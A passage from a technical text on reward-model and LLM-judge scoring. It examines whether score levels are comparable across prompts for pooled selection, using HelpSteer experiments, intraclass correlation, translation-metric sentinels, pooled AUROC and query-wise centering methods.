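Raters for a preference model only compare two responses to the same prompt, so the person comparing poems and the person comparing tax advice don't need the same standards. Regression on ratings does need shared standards, because it treats a 3 for a poem and a 3 for tax advice as equally good even if different people gave them. Ordinal regression likewise assumes that all raters put the boundary between 2 and 3 at the same quality for every prompt. If raters instead grade each response against what one could reasonably expect for that prompt, the mean ratings for different prompts will be too similar, and so will the levels the scorer learns.

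*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings with preferences on the same prompts and responses. For each prompt, three to five annotators rated two responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which response they preferred and how strongly. Differences in helpfulness ratings correlated with the strength of preference at 0.90. But annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the ratings missed some finer differences.

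The team trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model on both kinds of data. On RewardBench, which measures within-query accuracy, regression on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. A plain Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5, and one that gave more weight to strong preferences scored 92.7. Fixing the level did not reduce ranking accuracy, at least on this benchmark. Training on the ratings first and then on the weighted preferences raised the score to 93.7, and pushing the network's weights further in the same direction raised it to 94.1.

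The scores of that last model show how little the Bradley-Terry loss does to hold a level in place. Its training began from a regression model with scores between 0 and 4. Afterwards its scores on the benchmark ran from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response with a score of −15 was as likely to be the worse of its pair as the better. (The final push on the weights probably widened the range.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that regression models suit filtering by an absolute threshold, whereas Bradley-Terry models allow only relative filtering, such as keeping the best of ten responses to a prompt. This conclusion follows from the losses and from what the scores look like, but they did not compare the two kinds of model in a filtering experiment. It is too strict as a practical rule, because three of the six released models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested on HelpSteer were trained on pairwise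 preferences, and selecting from a pool by those models' raw scores still worked well above chance.

Even on a fixed scale from 0 to 4, a 3 may not mean the same for every prompt. HelpSteer2's annotators rated two responses to the same prompt side by side, which may have encouraged them to use the scale to separate the pair. That could be one reason mean ratings hardly differ between prompts, though the data can't confirm it.

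One of the preference options did carry information about the level, because it let annotators declare both responses invalid. The guidelines give the example of two wrong answers to a question about the time in Singapore. A Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner, so the team excluded these annotations. A developer who wants to filter a pool would have good reason to keep them.

### Penalties that pin the sum near zero

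Another way to settle the offset is to add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss. Eisenstein and colleagues penalize the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. As a loss to minimize, their objective is

loss = −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)) + η · (r(x,y⁺) + r(x,y⁻))²

where η is a small positive number. The first term depends only on the difference between the scores and the second only on their sum, so we can minimize them separately. Whatever the best difference d is, the best sum is zero, and the scores become d/2 and −d/2. If a prompt has several pairs, the best offset makes the mean score across those pairs zero. The size of η doesn't change this solution; it only affects how hard training pulls toward it.

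Eisenstein and colleagues needed the penalty because they were combining several reward models into an ensemble. Suppose two models each score a pair of responses 2 and 1, and a third scores them −8.2 and −8.0. A cautious developer might use the lowest of the three scores for each response. That score always comes from the third model because its offset is so low, so the ensemble picks the second response, even though the other two models score the first a full point higher. With each model's pair centered at zero, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5 for the first two models and −0.1 and 0.1 for the third. The lowest scores are now −0.1 and −0.5, so the ensemble picks the first response. Taking the median causes a similar problem, but averaging doesn't, because the average of several offsets is another offset. Eisenstein and colleagues left their models of factual consistency unchanged because those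 were trained on labels for single examples, so their scores already had a fixed level.

For pooled selection, however, a zero mean for every prompt is only a convention. It would be correct if all prompts had equally good responses on average. In the six-answer example, the penalty would have the same effect as centering. It would remove the harmful offsets without replacing them with information about quality.

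Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, penalize a whole batch of training pairs at once, using the square of the mean of all its scores. This is much looser. If the scores for one prompt rise by 5 and those for another fall by 5, the batch mean and the penalty stay the same, but pooled selection may change completely. Training draws new random batches at each step, so there is still some pressure on individual prompts. For batches of B pairs, the average penalty is

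(overall mean)² + (variance of the pair means) / B

With 128 pairs in a batch, the penalty therefore weights the spread between prompts 128 times less than the overall mean, which has no effect on which responses a pool keeps. Hong and colleagues use the penalty for a different purpose, to limit extreme scores, after finding that Bradley-Terry training makes the sizes of the network's internal vectors spread out too much. It improved accuracy on the complex tasks of the benchmark RM-Bench by more than 5 percent, but accuracy on pairs doesn't measure whether score levels became more comparable across prompts.

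### Prompt means that a linear model can predict

Hasanaliyev and colleagues found that the mean score for a prompt is predictable from the prompt alone, even though the Bradley-Terry loss leaves offsets free. They tested this before using expected rewards to route prompts between language models.

They took 4,000 prompts, 1,000 each from general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. Five language models answered every prompt 32 times, and three Bradley-Terry reward models scored the answers. A separate, off-the-shelf network turned each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its content. They fitted a linear model on half the prompts to predict the mean of the 32 scores from the embedding, and tested it on the other half.

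The predictions explained 46 to 59 percent of the variance in prompt means for the reward model OpenAssistant-RM, depending on which language model had written the answers. The range was 29 to 45 percent for GRM-2B-RM and 22 to 44 percent for InternLM-RM. Part of this explained variance comes from differences between the four categories. Within a category, the predictions still explained 19 to 50 percent for OpenAssistant-RM, but results for the other two reward models were less consistent. For GRM-2B-RM, the predictions explained 51 to 61 percent on coding but mostly close to none on mathematics. In a few cases the predictions were worse than guessing the category's average.

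The test prompts were new to the linear model, so the levels can't be a separate random number for each prompt. Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest two explanations, both labelled as speculation. One is that reward models start as pretrained language models and then see many prompts with only a few responses each, which may favour a single scale for all prompts. The other is that some responses, such as refusals, get low scores whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts a common reference point.

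Both explanations are plausible, and either would make the levels at least partly meaningful. A third explanation also starts from the pretrained network but doesn't require the levels to be meaningful. A typical reward model turns the prompt and response into a vector h(x,y) and computes the score as the dot product of h with a fixed vector W. The mean score for a prompt is therefore the dot product of W with the mean of h over the responses to it. That mean vector reflects what the prompt is about, and so does an embedding of the prompt from another language model. If the two are roughly linearly related, a linear model can predict the mean scores from the embeddings for any W, even one chosen at random.

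This is plausible because W starts as a random vector. Hong and colleagues show that its gradient contains only the difference between the h vectors of the two responses in a pair, so whatever the two have in common doesn't train W. They also found that the length of W stays close to its initial value, and argue that training changes W little. If much of the random starting direction survives, part of each prompt's level comes from the random initialization, even though we can predict it from the prompt. A simple control would be to replace W with a new random vector and see how much of the predictability remains.

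The success of the routing doesn't show whether the score levels reflect quality, because offsets cancel in the router's comparisons and it would work just as well with meaningless levels. The team also tried multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and routing worked there too. So a prompt's content helps predict real performance, and some of the predictability in the main experiment may come from real differences in quality. But a mean score is the sum of mean quality and an offset, and a linear model that predicts the sum doesn't separate the two.

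For released models, some of it is evidently quality, since centering made their selections from HelpSteer worse. The predictability of the prompt means would not have shown that on its own. Suppose a reward model gave every coding response 2 extra points for no good reason. The prompt means would become easier to predict, because an embedding can identify code, and the top of the pool would fill with mediocre programs. The bad scorer in the six-answer example is an extreme case, since the prompt completely determines its offsets.

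## Measuring whether scores compare across queries

We can tell from a training loss which score levels to distrust, but not how much they would harm selection from a particular pool. To find out, we can run the selection and measure the quality of what it keeps. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski introduced a protocol for this, Poolwise, along with their HelpSteer experiments.

The measurement requires a table of candidates, at least one set of scores, quality labels that don't come from the scorer, the number K of candidates to keep, and a rule for breaking ties. Its result is the selected quality, which is the mean label of the K candidates selected by score. This can be compared with the mean label of the whole pool, which random selection would achieve on average, and with the mean of the K highest labels, which is the maximum for any selection.

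The protocol reports within-query accuracy separately because this measure omits part of what a pooled selection depends on. It counts only pairs with different labels, so a query whose candidates all have the same label contributes nothing. Such queries can be common. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski sampled six responses to each of 541 prompts from IFEval, where a program can check whether a response follows the instructions. All six responses passed for 218 prompts and all six failed for 54, so about half the prompts have no effect on within-query accuracy. But a good pooled selection would take as many responses as it could from the 218 prompts and none from the 54.

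Judging scorers by selected quality instead of accuracy can change which one we choose. One test used half of the HelpSteer prompts to pick the best of nine scorers by each criterion, checked the choices on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Both criteria picked the same model in one direction but different models in the other, where the model chosen for selected quality kept responses with a mean rating of 3.40, against 3.32 for the model chosen for accuracy. The criteria agreed in both directions after removing the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating, which accuracy ignores. A single disagreement is weak evidence, but it depended on those prompts.

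When a language model rates responses from 1 to 5, most of the pool may get the same rating. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 5 as its most probable rating for 77 percent of the responses in HelpSteer2. If we kept the top 30 percent by that rating, every kept response would be a 5, and the tie rule alone would determine which ones we kept. The tie rule must not depend on the labels, even by accident. If a file lists better responses first and the program keeps the first ones it finds, the order of the file inflates the scorer's measured performance. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski avoid most ties by using the probability-weighted mean of the five ratings.

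We estimate uncertainty by resampling whole prompts. Responses to the same prompt share an offset, so treating them as independent would understate the uncertainty. For each resample, we draw prompts at random with replacement and repeat the selection on the new pool, with a new cutoff. The interval covers the middle 95 percent of the results. To compare two scorers, we use the same draws for both.

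If candidates will be selected with a fixed threshold, the test should use one too, and should report both how many candidates are accepted and how good they are. When thresholds set on HelpSteer accepted far more HelpSteer2 responses than intended, the mean rating of the accepted responses stayed at 3.2 to 3.4, but the share rated below 2 rose from at most about 3 percent to between 3 and 9 percent.

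### Where a selection loses quality

Selected quality shows how well a scorer did, but not why. Two pieces of arithmetic help with that. The first compares two selections A and B of the same size K:

U(B) − U(A) = (share of the selection exchanged) · (mean quality of the promoted − mean quality of the displaced)

In the six-answer example, the scorer with bad offsets kept C1, C2 and B1, while the best selection was A1, A2 and B1, so two of the three answers differ. A1 and A2 have a mean quality of 0.8, and C1 and C2 have a mean of 0.2, so the mean quality of the two selections differs by 2/3 · 0.6 = 0.4. The identity is useful because a small change in selected quality can come from exchanging many candidates of similar quality or a few of very different quality. In the first case, the two selections may differ a lot in topic or length even though their mean quality is about the same.

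The second calculation separates errors in the order of candidates from errors in how many places each query gets. We keep the scorer's order within every query but choose how many candidates to take from the top of each list, for a total of K. The *prefix oracle* is the highest quality we can reach this way. *Allocation headroom* is the prefix oracle minus the selected quality. *Ordering headroom* is the quality of the best possible selection minus the prefix oracle.

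| Scorer | Selection | Selected quality | Prefix oracle | Allocation headroom | Ordering headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order, bad offsets | C1, C2, B1 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Right order, centered | A1, B1, C1 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Order swapped within prompts | A2, A1, B2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.07 |

Ties aside, adding a suitable offset to each query's scores can produce any allocation of places. The prefix oracle is therefore the best result any set of offsets could give, and changing the offsets doesn't change it. If two sets of scores have the same order within every query, any difference in their selected quality comes entirely from a difference in allocation headroom. The loss from centering scores on HelpSteer is one example.

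For the six reward models on HelpSteer, allocation headroom was 0.36 to 0.48 rating points and ordering headroom was only 0.035 to 0.055. Because the prefix oracle chooses its allocation using the labels, this gap doesn't show that the models rank responses almost perfectly and lose nearly everything through their offsets.

A random scorer shows the problem. Suppose half of all responses pass some check, independently of the prompt, and each prompt has four responses. Keeping the top 30 percent by random score gives a pass rate of 50 percent, while a perfect selection would give 100. Someone who knows the labels can reach 94 percent while still taking each prompt's responses in score order, by taking several from prompts where the first few pass and none from most prompts where the first one fails. So allocation headroom is 44 percentage points and ordering headroom is 6, roughly the same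 split as for the six reward models, even though the random order is worthless.

A single scorer's allocation headroom partly reflects rating noise and lucky prefixes that no real scorer could exploit, so the measure is best for comparing versions of the same scorer that differ only in their levels or scales.

### Query means and residuals

When we have labels but no particular retention in mind, we can look at how scores vary within and between queries. We write each score as the mean for its query plus a residual:

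s(x,y) = m(x) + e(x,y)

The variance of the scores is the variance of m plus the variance of e, and the between-query share is the fraction that comes from m. With few candidates per query, the variance of the observed means overestimates the variance of m. If every query has two candidates and quality doesn't depend on the query, the means still vary by chance, and they account for about half the total variance.

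The *intraclass correlation* corrects for this. Let W be the average variance within queries and B the variance of the query means multiplied by n, the number of candidates per query. The estimate is

share = (B − W) / (B + (n − 1) · W)

If the query makes no difference, B and W are equal on average, so the estimate is near zero and can be slightly negative. For the true qualities in the six-answer example, B is 0.18 and W is 0.02, so the share is 0.80.

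The same split explains what a correlation over the whole pool measures. Write b_s and b_u for the between-query shares of the scores and the labels, r_b for the correlation between their query means, and r_w for the correlation between their residuals. The pooled correlation is then

r = r_b · √(b_s · b_u) + r_w · √((1 − b_s) · (1 − b_u))

The first term measures agreement about queries, and the second measures agreement about candidates for the same query. If most of the variance lies between queries, the second term hardly matters.

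### A judge with better levels than rankings

The clearest case of this is Landesberg's audit of GPT-5 as a judge. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels over the whole pool, but 0.27 within prompts. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the four candidates for each prompt came from similar Llama models. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the labels.

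With these numbers the formula gives weights of about 0.77 and 0.22, so agreement within prompts accounts for only 0.06 of the pooled correlation of 0.47. If GPT-5 had ranked the responses to each prompt at random, with everything else unchanged, the pooled correlation would still be 0.41. With perfect agreement within prompts, it would be 0.63. Landesberg proves that a pooled correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any level of success in best-of-n.

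GPT-5's *recovery*, its share of the gain that perfect choice would bring over random choice, was 21 percent. The response it scored highest was the best of the four 31.6 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. If the scores and labels were normally distributed and had no ties, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation of 0.27, so ties and other departures from those assumptions lowered it by several percentage points.

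This is the opposite of the failure in the six-answer example. The 0.47 figure is relevant to pooled selection but not to best-of-n.

Asking GPT-5 to compare responses directly recovered much of the missing signal, at least for pairs. On 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent, and recovery in best-of-2 rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. Five hundred of the pairs contained a deliberately bad response, which made the task easier for both methods. GPT-5 could often identify the better response even when its scores were too coarse to record the difference. In 3,662 pairs, it had given both responses the same score although the labels differed. When it compared them directly, it chose one in nearly all of these pairs, and 78.5 percent of those choices were right.

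The improvement did not hold in a stricter test, where the judge compared every pair among four responses. Recovery fell from 26.2 to 12.3 percent for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8 to 68.6 percent for GPT-5 on 40 prompts, while the comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8 percent is so far from the 21 percent in the main audit that only the difference between methods means much. Comparisons within a prompt wouldn't be enough for pooled selection even if they had improved recovery.

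Adding the deliberately bad response to each prompt's candidates raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21 to 67 percent, though GPT-5 was no better at separating the good responses. Because a correlation can easily mislead in this way, a test pool should contain the same kinds of candidates as the pool used for the real selection.

Landesberg also recalibrated the scores of five judges with one increasing function per judge. The pooled correlation rose by about 23 percent on average, but recovery barely changed. Apart from ties, the top 30 percent of the pool would stay the same. A higher correlation after recalibration is therefore not evidence that either kind of selection improved.

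### Do reward models separate prompts too much?

If a scorer's levels reflected only real differences in quality, we might expect its between-query share to match that of human ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found much larger shares. On HelpSteer2, the six reward models had shares from 0.34 to 0.64, compared with −0.01 for the human ratings. On HelpSteer, 18 reward models and judges had shares from 0.45 to 0.65, compared with 0.26 for the human ratings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, used as judges, fell in the same ranges.

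Part of the gap on HelpSteer comes from rating noise. Only one person rated each response, and individual errors add to the variance within prompts, which lowers the human share. Correcting for this raises the share from 0.26 to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable we assume a single rating to be. At 0.55, the gap disappears for several of the models. Noise can't explain the gap on HelpSteer2, because a share near zero stays near zero after correction. The share there was 0.02 across more than 10,000 training prompts, though rating responses side by side may have lowered it.

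Prompt length gives a more direct sign of an offset. All 17 scorers tested for this gave lower scores, on average, when responses answered the longer half of the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts. The gaps ranged from 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings differed by only 0.05, which could be chance, and 10 of the 17 scorers had a clearly larger gap than the humans. Selecting from a pool with those 10 would favour short prompts with little support from the human ratings.

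Rewording the prompts, by contrast, moved the scores of the six reward models by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average. So the levels are fairly stable properties of a prompt and its responses.

To find out where the levels come from, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored every response with its prompt replaced by one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." The between-query share was still 0.44 to 0.79 on HelpSteer across the scorers they tested this way, so the levels don't come only from reading the prompt. Responses to one prompt tend to share a subject, a format and a rough length, so a scorer can give them similar scores even without the original prompt.

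But the levels changed completely for some models. The reward model URM had a share of 0.58 with the real prompts and 0.54 with the fixed instruction, yet the correlation between the two sets of prompt means was only 0.01. Across the six reward models, the correlation between mean scores and mean human ratings also fell, from 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts to between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction. The useful part of the levels therefore depends on how the responses fit the prompt, and it can be mostly lost even when the share barely changes.

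The reverse test keeps the reply fixed and varies the prompt. It pairs each HelpSteer2 prompt with the same polite non-answer, which should be about equally unhelpful everywhere. The correlation between the non-answer's scores and the prompts' usual mean scores ranged from −0.30 to 0.40, depending on the model. If each prompt simply added its own constant to every reply's score, the correlation would have been strongly positive. Such a constant therefore can't be the main source of the differences in mean score between prompts, unless the models score such an odd reply in an unusual way.

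The sibling-rating probe predicts a response's score from its human rating and the rating of a sibling, which is another response to the same prompt. If the sibling's rating improves the prediction, the score contains something that responses to that prompt have in common. On HelpSteer, the coefficient on the sibling's rating was positive for all 18 scorers, ranging from 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations of score per standard deviation of rating. The coefficient on the response's own rating ranged from 0.39 to 0.59.

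Even a perfect scorer would have a positive sibling coefficient, so a positive value doesn't necessarily mean that one response's quality leaks into another's score. A single rating is a noisy measure of quality, so when some prompts have better responses than others, the sibling's rating adds information about the response's true quality. Assume that rating noise is independent and the human share is 0.26. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.62, meaning that 62 percent of their variance is real quality, a perfect scorer would have a sibling coefficient of about 0.13. With a reliability of 0.83, it would be about 0.05. The observed coefficients are in roughly the same range.

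The sibling probe can detect only score levels that follow human ratings, so it also misses offsets that look harmless but still do damage. An offset unrelated to quality is uncorrelated with either rating, so it only shrinks both coefficients by making the scores more spread out.

### Why a share can't pick the scorer

Suppose the six-answer scorer has offsets of −0.6, 0 and +0.6 for queries A, B and C. Its mean scores are then 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the reverse of the true means. Within-query accuracy is still 100 percent. The between-query share is 0.80, the same as for the true qualities, because it measures how far apart the queries are and not whether the right ones score highest. But the top three answers are C1, C2 and B1, with a mean quality of 0.33.

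The share can also change when the selection doesn't. On HelpSteer2, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a share of 0.32 when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used its expected ratings, and 0.46 when they replaced those ratings with their ranks in the pool. Both versions keep the same responses at any retention, because ranking the whole pool preserves its order.

The share was a poor guide in practice. Among the nine scorers on HelpSteer, the one with the lowest share selected responses rated 0.04 to 0.09 points below the best available selection. So did the scorer with the highest RewardBench accuracy and the scorer whose scores fell most when a response was paired with the wrong prompt.

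Comparing the means themselves is more informative, as long as the two means come from different responses. On HelpSteer2, the six reward models' prompt means correlated with the human means at 0.36 to 0.55, even though the ratings have practically no prompt-level component. Both means used the same two responses, so agreement about individual responses raised the correlations. With scores from one response and ratings from the other, the correlations were all within 0.08 of zero.

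On HelpSteer, this stricter comparison still found agreement. The models' mean scores on half of each prompt's responses correlated at 0.22 to 0.31 with the mean human ratings of the other half, while human ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.38. The models predicted a prompt's level nearly as well as two human ratings could. On a set of Reddit posts with votes as labels, the models' correlations were only 0.00 to 0.09, compared with 0.54 for the votes. Votes partly reflect how many people saw a post, which a scorer can't know from the text, so the low correlations don't necessarily mean the models' levels are bad. But they do show that a result on one dataset may not hold on another.

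### Translation metrics that never receive the translation

Machine translation researchers faced the same problem when choosing metrics. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly contest for programs that score translations, and the organizers rank these programs by how well their scores agree with human ratings. The source sentence is the query, and translations of it by different systems are the candidates. In the early contests, annotators ranked up to five translations of one sentence, so the organizers could only compare translations of the same sentence. Once annotators began rating each translation on its own, the organizers could also correlate the programs' scores with human ratings over the whole pool. They chose to do so in 2021, arguing that splitting the translations into groups would give only a partial view.

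In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) tested this choice with deliberately limited metrics called sentinels. They trained each sentinel to predict human ratings from only one input: the source sentence, a reference translation, or the candidate translation. The first two sentinels give every translation of a sentence the same score, so they are useless for choosing between translations.

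The source-only metric still ranked fourth on the 2023 Chinese-to-English data when all translations were pooled, ahead of COMET, an established neural metric, and GEMBA-MQM, which uses GPT-4. When the correlation was computed separately for each source sentence and then averaged, the source-only metric fell to the bottom and GEMBA-MQM rose from seventh to joint first.

Some sentences are harder to translate than others. Perrella and colleagues give the example of a metric that penalizes names. If systems make more mistakes in sentences with many names, the penalty correlates with human ratings across the pool, even though names don't make a translation bad. The penalty has little effect among translations of the same sentence, since they should all contain the same names. Perrella and colleagues suspect that the best of the trained metrics have learned such shortcuts along with real signs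 of quality.

Whether this counts as cheating depends on the decision. A source-only score can't help someone choose the best translation of a given sentence, but it can help someone filter a large collection, because dropping the hard sentences does raise average quality. Reward models behave similarly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected HelpSteer responses without looking at them, using only the mean score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. The selected responses had mean ratings of 3.02 to 3.15, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.21 to 3.36 for selection by the models' normal scores in the same test.

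A predictor that uses only the query is a good baseline for any pooled evaluation. If a scorer barely beats this baseline, it is mostly selecting among queries, and the person filtering the pool may not want to discard the hard ones.

DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, responded with a measure that excludes comparisons between sentences. Their *Pairwise Difference Pearson* takes every pair of translations of the same sentence, computes the difference in metric score and in human score, and correlates the two sets of differences. Each pair appears in both directions, so the differences average zero and the measure becomes

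PDP = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / √( Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² · Σ (yᵢ − yⱼ)² )

where x is the metric's score, y is the human score, and the sums run over all pairs within sentences. Any offset cancels in each difference. If every sentence has n translations, the sum in the numerator equals 2n times the sum of the products of the residuals, and the sums in the denominator work the same way. PDP is then exactly the correlation between residuals that Landesberg used for the GPT-5 audit.

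On the 2024 English-to-German data, the source-only metric ranked 13th of 26 by pooled correlation, with a score of 0.262, and last by PDP, with a score of zero. When the two researchers added a random offset to each sentence's human scores and compared the altered scores with the originals, only the pooled correlation fell.

Averaging a separate correlation for each sentence also removes offsets, but it gives every sentence equal weight. If one translation of a sentence has a trivial error and the rest are perfect, that error alone determines the sentence's correlation. PDP gives more weight to sentences with large differences. The candidate-only metric, which can judge fluency but not accuracy, dropped from 11th place under the averaged correlation to 16th under PDP. However, PDP is sensitive to extreme outliers and query-level scales, which have little effect on the averaged correlation.

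PDP is an improvement for choosing a translation metric to pick the best of several translations. But it would hide differences in score level, which matter when filtering a collection with one threshold, because two metrics with the same PDP can have completely different levels.

### Pooled AUROC and a filter that changed one prompt

In retrieval, the counterpart of the pooled correlation is AUROC computed over many queries at once. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant item scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counting as half. When many queries are pooled, almost all of these comparisons are between items from different queries.

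In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) study their chatbot memory system, which summarizes old conversations and can restore an original passage when a question needs a missing detail. For each of 75 questions, they took one passage from a conversation that contained the answer and one from a conversation that did not. They compared BM25, a standard formula based on shared words, with a score called Z, which adds up how much restoring the passage changes the model's next-word probabilities.

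Z put the right passage first for 74 of the 75 questions and BM25 for 71, but the pooled AUROC was 0.838 for Z and 0.911 for BM25. The pooled AUROC compares each of the 75 relevant passages with each of the 75 irrelevant ones. Only 75 of these 5,625 comparisons (1.3 percent) involve the same question, so it measures almost nothing about ranking within a question. Z would show this pattern if it scored both passages high for some questions, but Knight and colleagues did not test a version with such shifts removed.

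The reversal also depends on how relevance is labeled. When a passage counted as relevant only if restoring it improved the model's answers, Z also scored higher than BM25 on the pooled measure, at about 0.84 to 0.86 against 0.78 to 0.80. A passage can contain the answer and still not improve the model's answers, for instance because the summary already covers it.

Even the appropriate pooled measure may not predict what a filter keeps. The system used a single BM25 cutoff for all questions, set low enough to keep about 90 percent of the helpful passages. That cutoff depended on the third-lowest score among 37 helpful passages, while AUROC averages over all of them. On the test panel, an embedding model ranked helpful passages slightly better than BM25, but a few of them scored so low that a cutoff chosen the same way kept more of the panel than BM25's did.

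On the full archive, the BM25 cutoff admitted 1,096 of 1,192 passages. Most of those never reached the model because its context window could hold only about four passages per question. The model received 291 passages with the cutoff and 292 without it. The cutoff changed the prompt for one of 75 questions and reduced input tokens by 0.096 percent.

Knight and colleagues give a simple way to tell in advance whether the filter will change the prompt. If the system adds whole passages in a fixed order and skips any that don't fit, we can run it once without the filter and check the scores of the passages it includes. The filter will change the prompt only if at least one of these passages scores below the cutoff. In a replay with a window large enough for the whole archive, the original cutoff saved 7.3 percent of the tokens, with the same scores and AUROC.

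## Subtracting or rescaling scores query by query

If a scorer selects badly because its scores are too high for some queries relative to others, we can adjust the scores before pooling them. We can subtract each query's mean score, divide by the standard deviation of its scores, or replace the scores with ranks. These methods all preserve the order within a query, but each discards information, so they help only if that information was mostly error.

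### What each method discards

In the table, r is a candidate's score, m is the mean score for its query, and n is the number of candidates for that query.

| Method | New score | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling centering | r minus the mean of all n candidates | The query's level |
| Leave-one-out centering | r minus the mean of the other n − 1 candidates | The query's level |
| Reference centering | r minus the mean score of separately sampled responses | The level that the references share with the candidates |
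| Partial centering | r − λm | A fraction λ of the level |
| z-score | (r − m) divided by the query's standard deviation | Level and scale |
| Rank or quantile | Position within the query | Level, scale and the size of every gap |

Sibling centering and leave-one-out centering differ only by a factor:

r − (mean of all n) = ((n − 1)/n) · (r − mean of the other n − 1)

If every query has four candidates, the factor is always 3/4 and both methods keep the same responses. The choice between them matters when the number of candidates varies. Suppose scores vary within every query with a standard deviation of 1. After sibling centering, the standard deviation is 0.71 for queries with two candidates and 0.95 for queries with ten, so responses from the smaller groups rarely reach the top of the pool. After leave-one-out centering, the standard deviations are 1.41 and 1.05, so responses from the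 smaller groups reach the top too often. Reference centering avoids both problems if every query has the same number of references.

Selecting by rank keeps nearly the same number of responses for every query. The HelpSteer pool has 378 prompts with four responses each, so keeping 30 percent means keeping 454 responses. These are the 378 top-ranked responses, one per prompt, and 76 of the second-ranked ones. Every prompt keeps one or two responses, however good or bad they are. If we keep less than 25 percent, we are choosing among top-ranked responses that are all tied, so which prompts lose theirs depends only on how ties are broken, and a stricter cutoff no longer raises the expected quality.

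A z-score is less rigid, but it can exaggerate trivial differences. If four responses score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the last one has a z-score of 1.73, the highest possible in a group of four. If four others score 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, the best has a z-score of only 1.42. Sorting a pool by z-score would therefore place a response that beat its siblings by 0.01 above one that beat its own siblings by at least 0.4. If the 0.01 gap is just noise, dividing by the small spread makes it look like a real difference. Shrinkage does the opposite by pulling noisy scores closer together. With only two candidates, the z-scores are always 1 and −1 unless the scores tie, so they carry no more information than ranks.

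### How much of the mean to subtract

Centering treats a query's mean score as worthless, and using raw scores treats a point of mean score as equal to a point of difference within a query. We can derive the right weight by letting the two have different slopes. Suppose the expected quality of a candidate is

E[u | r, m] = a + b_W · (r − m) + b_B · m

Here b_W is the gain in quality when a candidate scores one point higher relative to its query's mean, and b_B is the gain when the mean itself is one point higher. If b_W is positive, dropping a and dividing by b_W doesn't change the order of the pool. We should therefore sort by

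(r − m) + (b_B/b_W) · m = r − λm, where λ = 1 − b_B/b_W

If the slopes are equal, λ is 0 and raw scores are best. If the queries' mean scores are unrelated to quality, λ is 1 and full centering is best. λ is negative if the scorer understates the differences between queries. It is above 1 if queries with higher mean scores tend to have lower quality, as in the six-answer example, where b_W is 1 and b_B is −0.43. There, λ = 1.43 selects A1, A2 and B1, the best possible top three, whereas full centering reached a mean quality of 0.60.

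The formula for the selection gain gives the loss from a wrong λ. Suppose r − m and m are independent and normal, each with variance 1, b_W is 0.4, and selection keeps the top 30 percent.

| b_B | Gain with raw scores | Gain with full centering | Best λ | Gain with best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 1.5 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.66 |

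Centering gains 0.46 in every row because it ignores the query means, however well they predict quality. Raw scores are already slightly better when b_B is only half of b_W. In general, raw scores beat full centering when b_B/b_W is greater than w/(1 + w), where w is the square root of the fraction of score variance that lies within queries. This threshold is 0.41 if half the variance lies within queries, and it never exceeds 0.5. The means can therefore be worth keeping even when they predict quality much less well than the differences within queries do.

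These figures assume that we know m exactly. If we estimate m from k references whose scores vary as much as the candidates' scores, the variance of the centered score rises from 1 to 1 + 1/k. The gain from centering is then 0.45 with twelve references, 0.41 with four and 0.33 with one. So with a single reference, centering does no better than raw scores even if the means are worthless, because estimating m adds as much noise as subtracting it removes.

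To estimate the slopes, we need a sample of quality labels that are comparable across queries. If raters used a different standard for each query, the estimate of b_B may be too small and the estimate of λ too large.

### Centering reward models on HelpSteer

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested reference centering on the six released reward models. For each of the 378 HelpSteer prompts, they sampled twelve new responses, six from Qwen3-1.7B and six from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They scored these with the same reward model, subtracted their mean score from the scores of the four rated responses, and kept the top 454 of the pool.

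| Reward model | Share of selection exchanged | Mean rating of promoted responses | Mean rating of displaced responses | Change in selected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
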